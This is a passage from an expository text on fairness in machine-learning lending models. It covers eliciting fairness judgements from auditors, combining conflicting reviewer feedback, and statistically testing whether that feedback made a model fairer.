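*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops most of these assumptions. Its auditor names one unfair pair per round, if there is one, and the auditor's sense of similarity can take any form and change from round to round. The algorithm turns each complaint into training cases. If the auditor objects that the clerk did too well compared with the nurse, the algorithm adds C copies of the clerk labelled as a defaulter and C copies of the nurse labelled as a repayer, then trains as usual. These labels are meant only to push the two scores towards each other, not to record who would repay.

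The proof requires the number of copies, C, to be at least (k + 1)/ε, where k is the number of applicants per round and ε is a margin for small violations. With 10 applicants and a margin of 0.1, one complaint adds at least 110 copies of each of the two people involved, or 220 cases, to a round with 10 real ones.

Both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so violations become rarer over time, though possibly slowly at first. If the algorithm chooses among 1,000 candidate models, the bound on violations after T rounds is 120 × √(6.9 × T). This bound exceeds T until about round 100,000, by which time the auditor has looked at a million applicants. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but neither paper tested it with a human auditor.

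The guarantee on violations also became weaker after publication, when Bechavod and colleagues found an error in their proof and corrected the theorem by adding a term. The new term compares the algorithm's accuracy in rounds without a complaint with that of the best policy that is fair in every round. If the algorithm is much more accurate in those rounds, the difference can offset violations in other rounds, and the theorem no longer guarantees that violations are rare. The researchers argue that this is unlikely when applicants are similar from round to round, and they assume in the rest of the paper that it doesn't happen.

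Later work has concentrated on who does the auditing. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) replaces the single auditor with a panel, on the grounds that every auditor has implicit biases and stakeholders may not agree to trust any one person. Each member still reports only the violations they see. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) develops more efficient algorithms for the same kind of feedback, including when the learner has only partial information, as lenders do about the people they reject.

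### Comparing models to find a person's measure

All these methods learn about pairs of people. Metric elicitation looks for the group measure that a person has in mind by asking which of two models is better. Srivastava and colleagues, whose crowd workers chose between models, tried to match each worker to one of a few existing measures. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, allow infinitely many measures, as long as they have a particular form. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the form is

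cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × gap in FPR + b₂ × gap in FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of defaulters who get a loan, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of repayers who do not. The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how bad each kind of mistake is, b₁ and b₂ measure how bad each gap between the groups is, and λ measures how much fairness matters compared with accuracy.

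Asking a person to choose between the lender's two models from the earlier example narrows the possible range for their λ. The original model has an overall false positive rate of 0.29 and a false negative rate of 0.19, with a gap of 0.2 between the groups in each. The second model gives group B the error rates of group A, which changes the overall rates to 0.40 and 0.10 and closes both gaps. For someone who minds both kinds of mistake equally and both gaps equally, the second model is better if λ is above about 0.05. Their choice therefore indicates whether their λ is above or below that value, and the next question can divide the remaining range.

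A person's answer normally depends on all the weights at once, so Hiranandani and colleagues choose pairs of models that let them separate the weights.

1. Both groups have the same error rates within each model. The gaps are zero, so the answers depend only on a₁ and a₂.
2. One group gets a trivial model, which accepts everyone or rejects everyone, and only the other group's error rates vary. It is then clear which group has the higher rate, and the answers reveal b₁ and b₂.
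3. One group gets random decisions. With the other weights known, the answers reveal λ.

Each step is a binary search that halves the range of possible values with every four questions. By the paper's formula, the whole procedure takes about 550 questions for two groups at a precision of 0.001. Five groups take about 3,600 at the same precision, because every pair of groups has its own weights. For two groups, a lender could reduce the total to about 80 by accepting a precision of 0.05 and skipping repeated passes that are unnecessary with only two outcomes.

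The researchers allow for some noise by assuming that a respondent may answer wrongly when two models have nearly the same cost but always answers correctly when the difference exceeds a threshold. The resulting error in the weights grows with the square root of that threshold. In their simulations, the part of the error that depends on the threshold would be about 0.02 for a threshold of 0.0001 and 0.22 for a threshold of 0.01. An error of 0.22 is large for weights between 0 and 1. The guarantee does not cover a tired respondent who clicks on the wrong model when the difference is obvious. In a binary search, such a mistake can eliminate the half of the range that contains the right answer.

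In simulations, the method recovered the weights closely and ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets almost perfectly. The respondents were programs whose preferences had exactly the assumed form, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show whether people judge fairness by such a measure.

### Whether people can answer such questions

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried a simpler version on ten people, all with a university education and half with no knowledge of machine learning. Participants chose between systems for diagnosing cancer, a task that did not involve fairness. Each system appeared as a flow chart and a bar chart of correct and incorrect diagnoses per 100 patients. The search had to find only one number, how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

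All ten participants knew whether a missed cancer or a false alarm was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two systems than to name a figure. Both findings support the basic idea of metric elicitation. The measures inferred from their answers varied widely. For one person, a missed cancer was less than twice as bad as a false alarm, and for two others it was 31 times as bad.

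To check the results, the researchers asked each person 15 more questions. The inferred measure predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine people and 73% for the tenth. These figures are hard to judge because the study had no baseline. A crude rule such as "choose the system that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the same answers.

Fairness questions are harder because respondents have to consider eight numbers instead of four (two error rates for each of two groups in each of two models). The second step of the search also produces strange questions, such as a choice between two lenders that both reject everyone in group B. A person may well refuse to choose, or react to the rejection of a whole group instead of the small difference the question is about.

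The assumed form of the measure is another weak point. In Luo and colleagues' study, loan applicants set limits on unfairness. Someone who accepts any gap up to 3% and nothing above it does not consider a gap of 10 points exactly twice as bad as a gap of 5. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows measures in which large gaps count disproportionately, which comes closer to such a view but requires finding more weights. No measure based on error rates can express an objection to the lender's use of telephone numbers. If that were a person's only objection, the search would still return a set of weights, and nothing in them would show that the objection was missing.

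Asking reviewers to compare people avoids error rates, but their answers can be inconsistent. Suppose a reviewer wants the nurse to do at least as well as the clerk, the clerk at least as well as a driver, and the driver at least as well as the nurse. Jung's framework allows these answers, but without slack the model has to give all three the same chance. Such circular answers may be common when the records differ in many ways, as they usually do in random pairs of defendants and did in the pairs that overloaded Cheng and colleagues' participants.

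A lender can test for both problems with little extra work. It can repeat a few pairs later in the session, with the two applicants in reverse order, and see how often the reviewer gives the same answer. It can also leave some comparisons out of the training data, as Ali and colleagues did, and check whether the learned rule predicts them better than a simple one, such as preferring the applicant with the higher income. If reviewers contradict themselves, the lender should show them pairs that differ in fewer ways. If they are consistent but the rule predicts their answers badly, the assumed form of the rule is probably wrong, and more questions of the same kind will not help.

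## Combining judgements that conflict

Reviewers can each be consistent and still want opposite things, and a lender has to combine their answers into one rule. Suppose the loan model gives home ownership a weight of 0, so owning a home doesn't affect the decision. A tenant wants to change the weight to −1, because owners have already had advantages that tenants lack. A loan officer wants to leave it at 0. A homeowner wants +1, because owners have more to lose if they default. The tenant's and homeowner's answers cancel out, so the average is 0 and the weight stays where the loan officer wanted it.

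Then a fourth reviewer joins and also asks for +1. The last column of the table shows the result for a homeowner whose other inputs add up to −0.1 in the earlier logistic regression formula. With a weight of 0, this applicant has a 48% chance of acceptance, so the model rejects them because they are below the 50% cutoff.

| Method | Weight with three reviewers | Weight with four | The applicant's chance with four |
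|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | +0.25 | 54% |
| Median | 0 | +0.5 | 60% |
| Vote for one of the proposed weights | Three-way tie | +1 | 71% |
| Average that counts the tenant three times | −0.4 | −0.17 | 43% |

The applicant gets the loan under three of the methods but not the fourth, even though the reviewers' opinions don't change. The methods also differ in how much a reviewer can gain by exaggerating. If the fourth reviewer asks for +9 instead of +1, the average rises to +2.25, while the median stays at +0.5.

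### Pooling feedback or keeping it apart

If a lender pools everybody's marks into one dataset and retrains a global model instead of choosing a formula, the training process determines how the marks are combined. If each mark counts the same, a reviewer who judges 100 files has ten times the influence of one who judges 10. Pooling can also turn a narrow majority into a uniform rule. If 60% of the marks on files like the nurse's are for acceptance and 40% are for rejection, a model that learns only from those marks estimates a 60% chance of acceptance and accepts every such applicant.

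Averaging people's weights can have the same effect. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that score people with fixed weights and then rank them. Suppose 60% of reviewers want to rank applicants by the value of their home, highest first, and 40% want the reverse order. If the majority's weight on home value is +1 and the minority's is −1, the average is +0.2. Any positive weight produces the majority's ranking, so no pair of applicants is in the order the minority wanted.

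Their alternative, the angular mean, treats each person's weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In this example, it lies 72° from the majority's direction and 108° from the minority's. If applicants' characteristics are spread evenly in all directions, two rankings agree on a share of pairs of applicants equal to 1 − angle/180°, where the angle is the one between their directions. The combined ranking therefore agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a group of people with the same weights agrees with the combined ranking on at least a share of pairs equal to the group's share of the population.

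However, the compromise can give another input a large weight that neither side asked for. For example, a direction 72° away from home value has a weight of 0.31 on home value and 0.95 on some other input.

On real data from 404 people about who should receive a donated kidney, all the methods did about equally well because people's weights were fairly similar. With only the two features that produced the most disagreement, the average gave the worst-off person 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement, and the angular mean gave 3.3 times. One person's proportional share among 404 is about 0.25%, so even the angular mean agreed with the worst-off person on fewer than 1% of the pairs in the rankings.

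A lender could instead train a personalised model on each reviewer's feedback. That works for an email program with one user, but a lender would have to choose whose model decides each application. The homeowner in the table has a 25% chance under the tenant's weight of −1 and a 71% chance under a weight of +1. Two identical applicants could get different decisions depending on whose model assessed them, which violates individual fairness. A bank might run separate models in countries where reviewers' views differ, but it would still need a single rule within each country.

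### Models that vote for people

Personalised models can still be useful as voters. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

The study began with 23 participants from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and a program learned how much weight they gave to factors such as travel time and poverty. Participants could then write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished, 10 thought the learned model represented them better. One man chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76% of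 his answers to new questions, compared with 90% for the learned model. According to *WeBuildAI*, he trusted the thought he had put into the rule more than his answers to the comparisons.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins a simple vote by three to two. Under the Borda rule, B, which everybody ranks first or second, wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C.

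This protection for the minority disappears when there are only two options. Without C on the list, A would win by 3 points to 2. A lender that decides each application separately can only accept or reject it, so the Borda rule gives the same result as a majority vote. The rule could make a difference if the lender ranked many applicants for a limited number of loans.

Participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally knew nothing about how the donations worked, and that the nonprofit did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Nearly all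 the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

The combined algorithm gave participants a say and, when tested on past donations, distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. But the researchers had defined equity in advance as giving more to organisations with greater need, and they did not test the algorithm on new deliveries.

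*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that a system built from many people's models could instead weight decisions by contribution. That would favour people whose models improve the results most, who may not be the people with the most at stake. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes the more basic objection that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. For instance, a tenant who thinks the lender should offer smaller loans to more people cannot express this by ranking applicants.

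### Choosing whose labels count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that makes the choice of voters explicit. The developer starts with a dataset labelled by people from different groups and decides how many seats each group will have on a jury. A model predicts how each labeller would judge a new case. The system then repeatedly draws jurors to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted verdicts, and takes the median of those averages.

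Suppose 80% of a lender's reviewers are citizens and 20% are foreign workers. 20% of the citizens and 90% of the foreign workers would call a certain rejection unfair. Across the whole pool, that is 34% of reviewers, so the rejection stands. On a jury with six seats for each group, the expected share is 55%, so the lender reverses the decision.

The developer has to defend the seat allocation openly, which is better than letting it depend on who happened to sign up. However, the jurors' judgements are predictions of how real people would judge, and predictions about a small group may rest on very few labels. Filling half the seats from five foreign workers would give those five a lot of influence, and they may not agree with other foreign workers.

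### Negotiating a measure

Voting records disagreement but gives people little reason to reconsider. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) had people negotiate instead. They recruited 18 people who had no background in AI and whom credit decisions could affect. Each participant spent an hour exploring eight fairness measures on the German Credit data and ranked their top three. The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar rankings so that every team had something to negotiate. One person did not attend. Each team had an hour to agree unanimously on a measure, without help from the researchers.

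Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, which compares acceptance rates only among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment or credit history. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, including two who ranked these measures equal first.

The first team used majority votes to shorten the list, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to check conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness if somebody complained. In the second team, everyone explained their choices in turn, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed too, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It finally agreed on conditional statistical parity followed by both individual measures. In the third team's debate, a few members did most of the talking. The team chose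 counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All the teams reached agreement by keeping the rival measures, which is a reasonable compromise if the lender can meet all of them. If a change to the model improves one measure and worsens another, the agreement gives only an order of priority. The teams did not have to agree on how much unfairness to allow, and members' individual limits for gaps between groups ranged from 0% to 30%.

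Luo and colleagues also calculated the result under a points system, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity came first with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Yet all three teams included counterfactual fairness, and only one included consistency. A member of the first team had argued that consistency was too hard to explain because it depends on which applicants count as neighbours. Discussion can bring out problems like this that a points total would not show, but it also gives more influence to people who argue well.

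### Negotiating over the data

*FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns D-BIAS, the tool for editing causal graphs, into a five-player game. The players take the roles of a hiring agency, an employer, a manager, co-workers and a union representative. They share a causal graph of 4,000 invented job candidates and take turns adjusting the strength of its arrows, but cannot add, delete or reverse any. The tool then generates new data and shows how each player's preferred candidates fare. After every round, the players say whether they accept the graph, and they play another round unless everyone does.

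The researchers ran four games with 20 volunteers. In three games, players were given preferences along with their roles, while in the fourth, players had experience of the roles and chose their own preferences. Players reached agreement in all four games, after two to five rounds. They gave an average score of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that the activity had led to a fairer system.

The agreement reduced accuracy, but the players could not see this because the designers had hidden the accuracy figures to avoid overloading them. Accuracy fell from 76% to 69% in one game and to 63% in the other three. The researchers' parity score, where higher is better, rose from 36 to between 46 and 48. The average share of a candidate's nearest neighbours who got a different outcome fell from 22% to between 0.04% and 3.2%, which Behzad and colleagues count as a large gain in individual fairness. But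 a model that gives almost everyone the same answer would also score well on both measures, so the improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates each model accepted.

People also agree more easily when nothing is at stake, and the researchers acknowledge that real stakeholders might be less willing to compromise. No one played a job applicant, and in three games the players accepted a poor result for candidates with little work experience, although at least one player had wanted to help them. The four groups started with the same data and ended with different graphs, so an employer using the tool would get a rule that depended partly on who played.

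### What counts as bad feedback

Every method so far assumes that people answer in good faith and with some care. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) warns that people who are poorly informed or spend too little time on a question may give inconsistent answers, which produce poor models of their views. A developer can often detect such answers without judging what is fair, for example by repeating questions or checking whether someone marked 200 files in two minutes.

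A hostile reviewer who wants to keep foreign workers from getting loans may answer very consistently, so the developer needs a fairness measure to judge the feedback as bad. That judgement can depend on which measure the developer uses. Suppose a reviewer's corrections lead the lender from the earlier example to give group B the same true and false positive rates as group A. This removes a bias under equalized odds, but it makes precision unequal, so a developer who monitors precision would conclude that the reviewer had introduced a bias.

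Discarding contributors who worsen the chosen fairness measure also removes honest people with a different idea of fairness. Discarding those who disagree with most reviewers is no safer. If one reviewer in ten is a foreign worker and they all object to the same rule, the filter would discard their objection as noise. It is probably better to limit everyone's influence, by using medians or capping how many of each person's marks count, though someone with many accounts could get around this.

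Another option is to give less weight to people who fail a test of understanding. The test has to measure their understanding rather than ask them to rate it, because people judge their own understanding poorly, as Verheyden and colleagues found with FairAware. But a test can shift power between groups. Suppose there are ten reviewers from each of two groups, eight from group A and four from group B pass, and those who fail count half. Group A then has 9 votes and group B has 7. A lender could reasonably weight votes this way when reviewers choose measures or change feature weights, but it has much less reason to do so when they only say whether a rejection was unfair.

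### Guiding people instead of excluding them

Yang, Arai and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, tried to change how people judge. They asked 459 crowd workers to assess 100 invented people, guessing either who had a high income or who was a high credit risk. They kept 99 workers who favoured white people in the income task or men in the credit task by at least three percentage points.

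Fifty of these participants saw only statistics about their own answers, such as the shares of white and non-white people they had rated as high earners. The other 49 also received guidance. A program built a model of each participant's criteria from their answers, trained a fairer version of it and showed the participant both models. It also picked out people the participant had assessed and suggested fairer assessments of them. After five rounds, everyone took a final test.

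Many people in both groups became less biased, and the guidance made no significant difference to how much they improved. However, more people in the guided group agreed that the task had made them reconsider fairness (29 of 49, compared with 21 of 50 in the other group). Some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with either treatment, because people selected for high bias scores tend to score lower the next time, and there was no untreated group for comparison. The selection threshold was also low. If about 37 of the 100 profiles in the income test were of white people, the same share as in the full set, rating one more of them as a high earner would raise the score by 2.7 points.

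The larger problem is that "biased" here meant departing from demographic parity. Yang and colleagues had chosen profiles so that the two groups had equal shares of high earners or bad risks, which made equal rates a sensible target. Real groups of borrowers often repay at different rates, so a reviewer who predicted repayment accurately could miss this target. Eleven of the 49 guided participants noticed a difference between the program's idea of fairness and their own. If a lender trained its reviewers this way before collecting their feedback, the feedback would partly reflect the lender's own opinion. Showing people their own figures is less intrusive, and in this experiment it reduced bias about as well.

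### When the majority is prejudiced

Feedback from the public can also entrench prejudice against a minority and make it look democratic. Suppose 90 of 100 reviewers are citizens and 10 are foreign workers. Sixty of the citizens want foreign-worker status to have a weight of −1, and everybody else wants 0. A majority vote and the median both give −1, and the average is −0.6, which is still a penalty. Requiring unanimity would prevent the penalty from being added, but if it were already in the model, one prejudiced reviewer could keep it there.

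One reply is that the law sets limits that feedback cannot cross. The lender can check each retrained model against those limits and reject any update that breaks them, however popular. But the limits are narrower than some researchers suggest. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but it does not require demographic parity (equal acceptance rates), although Yang and colleagues write that laws on housing and credit do. The law also protects only certain characteristics. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, Luo and colleagues found that people often wanted to protect others, such as being an unskilled worker, but a majority could still vote to penalise applicants for these.

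A lender can also over-represent the people a rule would affect, as jury learning allows. If each foreign worker's vote counts five times, the proposal in the example fails by 80 votes to 60. The outcome switches from pass to fail at a multiplier of three, so the lender should set the multiplier before it knows the result and justify it by what each group stands to lose. Letting participants set the weights may not help, since those in the food study gave the most votes to the organisation's own staff.

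Rights of appeal protect people whom the combined rule treats badly. The first team in the negotiation study proposed something similar when it reserved counterfactual fairness for complaints. An appeal works only if the person hearing it has the authority to depart from the rule and the applicant knows there is something to appeal against. Even then, a successful appeal, like an override, changes only one decision unless the lender also uses it to correct the model.

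## Testing whether feedback made the system fairer

When a lender retrains its loan model using its reviewers' combined judgements, comparing a fairness score before and after isn't enough to show that the new model is fairer. Retraining can change the score even if the reviewers' judgements contributed nothing, and another sample of applicants might have given a different result.

### A test in seven steps

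1. Record the baseline. The lender keeps a copy of the original model, with its acceptance and error rates for every group.
2. Choose the measures and protected attributes before collecting feedback. The lender names one main measure for one attribute and the smallest improvement that would matter.
3. Ask reviewers which notion of fairness they hold, and add a measure for any notion missing from the list. Besides the 31 of 66 participants whom Taka and colleagues classed as favouring counterfactual fairness, 25 chose a statement about groups and 9 chose similar treatment for similar people. The interface displayed only group measures, so most participants couldn't see how their feedback affected the kind of fairness they had chosen.
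4. Set aside cases that nobody will judge. Taka and colleagues' first study used 30,000 past applications for this. If the interface shows live fairness scores, the lender should calculate them on a separate set, or reviewers may adjust their feedback until the scores on the test cases look good.
5. Retrain the model on the feedback, and train some control models without it.
6. Run every model on the cases set aside and compare the results.
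7. Repeat the comparison on new applicants after deployment.

### What would have happened without the reviewers

Researchers testing automatic methods for reducing bias usually compare the new model with the original. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found this comparison in 254 of 308 experiments, while only 13 used a random baseline. Taka and colleagues also compared their retrained models with the original. This comparison shows whether a score changed, but not whether human judgement caused the change.

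The most informative control is to flip labels at random, with the same number in each direction as in the reviewers' feedback. If reviewers marked 40 rejections and 10 acceptances as unfair, a program picks 40 rejections and 10 acceptances at random from the same files, flips them, gives them the same weight as the reviewers' corrections and retrains the model. The lender repeats this perhaps 200 times.

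This control matters because flipping mostly rejections makes a model more lenient, and leniency alone can improve several fairness measures. In the earlier example, the model accepts 70% of group A and 45% of group B, a demographic parity ratio of 0.64. If it also accepted a random fifth of the people it now rejects, the rates would be 76% and 56%, and the ratio would rise to 0.74. The equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference would both fall from 0.20 to 0.16. If reviewers' feedback achieves only this, it has done no better on these measures than random flips would. If their model beats 195 of the 200 random versions, their choice of files probably mattered. A stricter control flips the same number of labels within each group as the reviewers did, which tests whether it mattered whom they picked or only how many were from group B.

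Another control retrains the model without feedback, because many learning programs use random numbers and two runs on the same data can produce different models. The control also needs the same tuning as the reviewers' version, because *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat methods designed for fairness. If that version received extra cases with recorded outcomes, as FairCaipi did, the control should receive them too.

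The lender should also check whether an automatic method could have achieved the same improvement. Reweighing is a natural choice, but the two models must be compared at an equal loss of accuracy, since a lender that ignores accuracy can get a perfect demographic parity ratio by accepting everybody. The lender can apply reweighing at several strengths. At half strength, for example, a weight of 1.08 becomes 1.04. The lender then uses cases outside the final test set to pick the version that loses as much accuracy as the reviewers' model, and compares the two models' fairness. If reweighing achieves better demographic parity, the lender can't cite the reviewers' improvement in that ratio as a reason for having asked them, although their feedback may still have succeeded if they wanted something else.

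Feedback can also be compared with a cruder baseline that needs no retraining. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) used a benchmark called Fairea, which replaces a growing, randomly chosen share of the original model's predictions and records fairness and accuracy at each stage. If the lender turned a random tenth of its decisions into acceptances, the ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.69 and accuracy would fall from 76.5% to about 74%. Feedback that lowers accuracy by two points should improve the ratio more than random replacement does.

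In *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024), existing automatic methods for improving fairness made both fairness and performance worse in 6.4% to 29.2% of cases. Doing better than one badly chosen method is therefore weak evidence for human feedback.

### How much of the change is noise

Suppose the lender tests a model on 500 applicants from each group, and the model accepts 70% of group A and 60% of group B. The ratio R is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. With n people in each group and acceptance rates a and b, its standard error is approximately

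R × √[(1 − a)/(n × a) + (1 − b)/(n × b)],

which comes to 0.04. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.78 to 0.94. The lender can't even tell whether the model meets the conventional 0.8 threshold. To narrow the interval to 0.02 either way, it would need about 8,000 people per group.

The lender could instead resample its data, a method called the bootstrap. For a similar ratio, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) got an interval of 0.349 to 0.384 from a formula and 0.349 to 0.385 from 1,000 resamples. Resampling can still be unreliable for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that many resamples of such groups may contain no accepted people, and that the resulting intervals can be off-centre and too narrow.

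Now suppose the retrained model accepts 63% of group B and still 70% of group A, raising the ratio to 0.90. If the lender had tested the two models on separate samples of this size, the interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.15. But both models can decide on the same 1,000 people:

| Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models accept | 345 | 295 |
| Only the new model accepts | 5 | 20 |
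| Only the old model accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both models reject | 145 | 180 |

The models disagree about only 35 people. An unusually strong set of applicants would raise both models' acceptance rates, so most of the sampling noise cancels out. The interval for the change is now a rise of 0.01 to 0.07. Separate samples would need about 12 times as many people to give an interval that narrow.

To resample for this comparison, the lender keeps each applicant's two decisions together.

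1. Draw 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' ratios from this one draw and subtract the old ratio from the new one.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For true and false positive rates, the lender draws separately from the repayers and the defaulters in each group.

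Pairing helps less if the new model reverses the direction of the gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) simulated comparisons of absolute gaps, which show the size of a gap but not which group is ahead. A positive link between the two models' predictions cut the variance of the estimated change roughly in half when both models favoured the same group, but raised it by half when they favoured opposite groups.

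Measured gaps are also misleading near zero. Chance can push an absolute gap above zero but never below it, so a model with no true gap appears to have one. In an example by Ceross and Zhu, the old model treats two groups equally and the update creates a gap of five percentage points. With 500 cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the average estimate of the increase is only three points. A lender could therefore underestimate how much feedback widened the gap for an attribute that started out equal. The demographic parity ratio has the same problem when it compares the highest and lowest rates, especially across many age groups.

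The plan should also state how the interval will be calculated. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits of true positive rates, treating changes of up to half a percentage point as too small to matter. An audit reached a conclusion only if its interval lay entirely within that margin or entirely to one side of it. With the percentile method from the steps above, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, three reached a wrong one and 1,919 were inconclusive. Flipping each interval around its estimate, another standard method, left its width unchanged but gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings that the gap had shrunk. A lender that chose between the methods after seeing the results could pick the one that showed success. The lender should also be prepared for an inconclusive result.

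All these intervals describe two finished models, so they don't show whether the feedback process would work again. To find that out, the lender has to retrain with different random numbers and, ideally, different reviewers. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) states the same limit for its own intervals, which hold each method's learned parameters fixed.

### Seventeen chances to improve

In their first study, Taka and colleagues calculated five measures of group fairness for each of three attributes (gender, marital status and age) and two measures of individual fairness, for a total of 17 outcomes. If feedback had no effect and each outcome were equally likely to improve or worsen, eight or nine would improve on average. If the outcomes were also independent, twelve or more would improve about 7% of the time.

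The outcomes aren't independent, which makes lopsided results more likely. For example, the average odds difference and the equal opportunity difference both depend on the gap in true positive rates. Testing each outcome separately at the usual 5% level doesn't solve the problem either, because with 17 independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" improvement is still about 35%. The study also tried three ways of using the feedback in a global model, which brings the total to 51 outcomes.

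The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in advance. The lender should still report the others, because choosing among many measures makes it easy to pick a flattering result. Hort and colleagues counted 109 measures in use and found that 45% of papers used only one. If the lender wants to treat all 17 outcomes as tests, it can divide the 5% threshold by 17, which gives about 0.3%. It can also compare the number of improved outcomes with the number for the random-flip models, which accounts for the links between measures. If the reviewers' model improves 13 outcomes and a typical random-flip model improves 12, the 13 improvements are weak evidence that the feedback helped.

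Percentages can also be misleading, so the lender should give the actual values. In one of Taka and colleagues' results, a measure for age worsened by 404%, but only from 0.0004 to 0.002.

### Fairer by which standard?

Even a well-controlled test can measure three different things: whether a formal measure of fairness improved, whether the model's outputs now match the judgments of the people who assessed it, and whether the people affected by the model consider it fairer.

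The lender can answer the first question with the paired comparison, as long as it also reports each group's rates. A gap can shrink because the better-off group does worse, even if the worse-off group does worse too. In US Census data on employment, Ceross and Zhu found that updating a model narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points, although the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.53 points.

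To test whether the model matches its reviewers, the lender needs judgements that it didn't use for training. Each reviewer could say what the lender should decide on 60 files, without seeing the model's decisions. The lender would train the new model on 40 of these judgements and count how often the old and new models agree with the reviewer on the other 20. Showing each reviewer a few files twice helps show how much agreement is possible, since a model is unlikely to match someone 95% of the time if that person gives the same answer only 80% of the time. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the lender should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole reviewers rather than single answers.

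Only the people affected can answer the third question, and the lender should ask rejected applicants too. It can randomly assign applicants to the old or the new model, explain the decision to them, and ask how fair it was without revealing which model made it. People tend to rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour, so a more lenient model has an advantage. Comparing it with a random-flip model that accepts as many people would remove most of that advantage.

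The answers can easily conflict. Suppose reviewers want the lender to stop rejecting people who have just qualified for a profession, like the nurse. If six of the 100 applicants in group A and two of the 100 in group B were rejected for this reason, accepting them all raises the acceptance rates to 76% and 47%. The model now does what the reviewers asked, but the demographic parity ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.62. The newly qualified will probably find the system fairer, while other rejected applicants in group B may not. Prejudiced reviewers can cause a sharper conflict. If the model learns to penalise foreign workers, it matches those reviewers better but becomes less fair to the workers and by most measures.

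A lender that reports only "fairness improved" doesn't reveal which measure of fairness it put first. If it collected feedback to give the public a say, agreement with the judges is the natural main outcome, and the formal measures are limits that the feedback must not breach. If it wanted to reduce a known disparity, the formal measure comes first.

### Testing again after deployment

A test result can go out of date as applicants, the economy and the model change. Rai, Tian and Xue treat such change as normal in FAIR, a design theory for AI fairness published in MIS Quarterly (2026). They argue that ideas of fairness depend on and conflict with one another, so a one-off correction cannot resolve the tensions. Instead, they say an organisation should keep repeating a cycle of "surfacing" problems and "resolving" them.

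In FAIR, AI agents monitor the system and refine it at three layers: the data, the model, and the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. People set the objectives, decide the trade-offs and oversee the process. For the lender, a growing gap might come from outdated records, a retrained model or the 50% cutoff, and each would need a different repair. Under the theory, stakeholders should also give structured feedback, so reviewers have a continuing role. In Livingston's *Q&A* (2026), Tian compares the approach to cybersecurity, where a single inspection is never enough, and says human oversight should increase with the stakes.

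This arrangement establishes who should act, but the organisation still needs a rule for deciding when a disparity is real. Twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Ceross and Zhu point to statistical methods designed for repeated inspection, which control this risk. The problem of multiple outcomes also returns when agents propose and test repairs. If an agent tries 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best fairness score, that score probably overstates how fair the model is, so people should approve the change only after a test on fresh cases.

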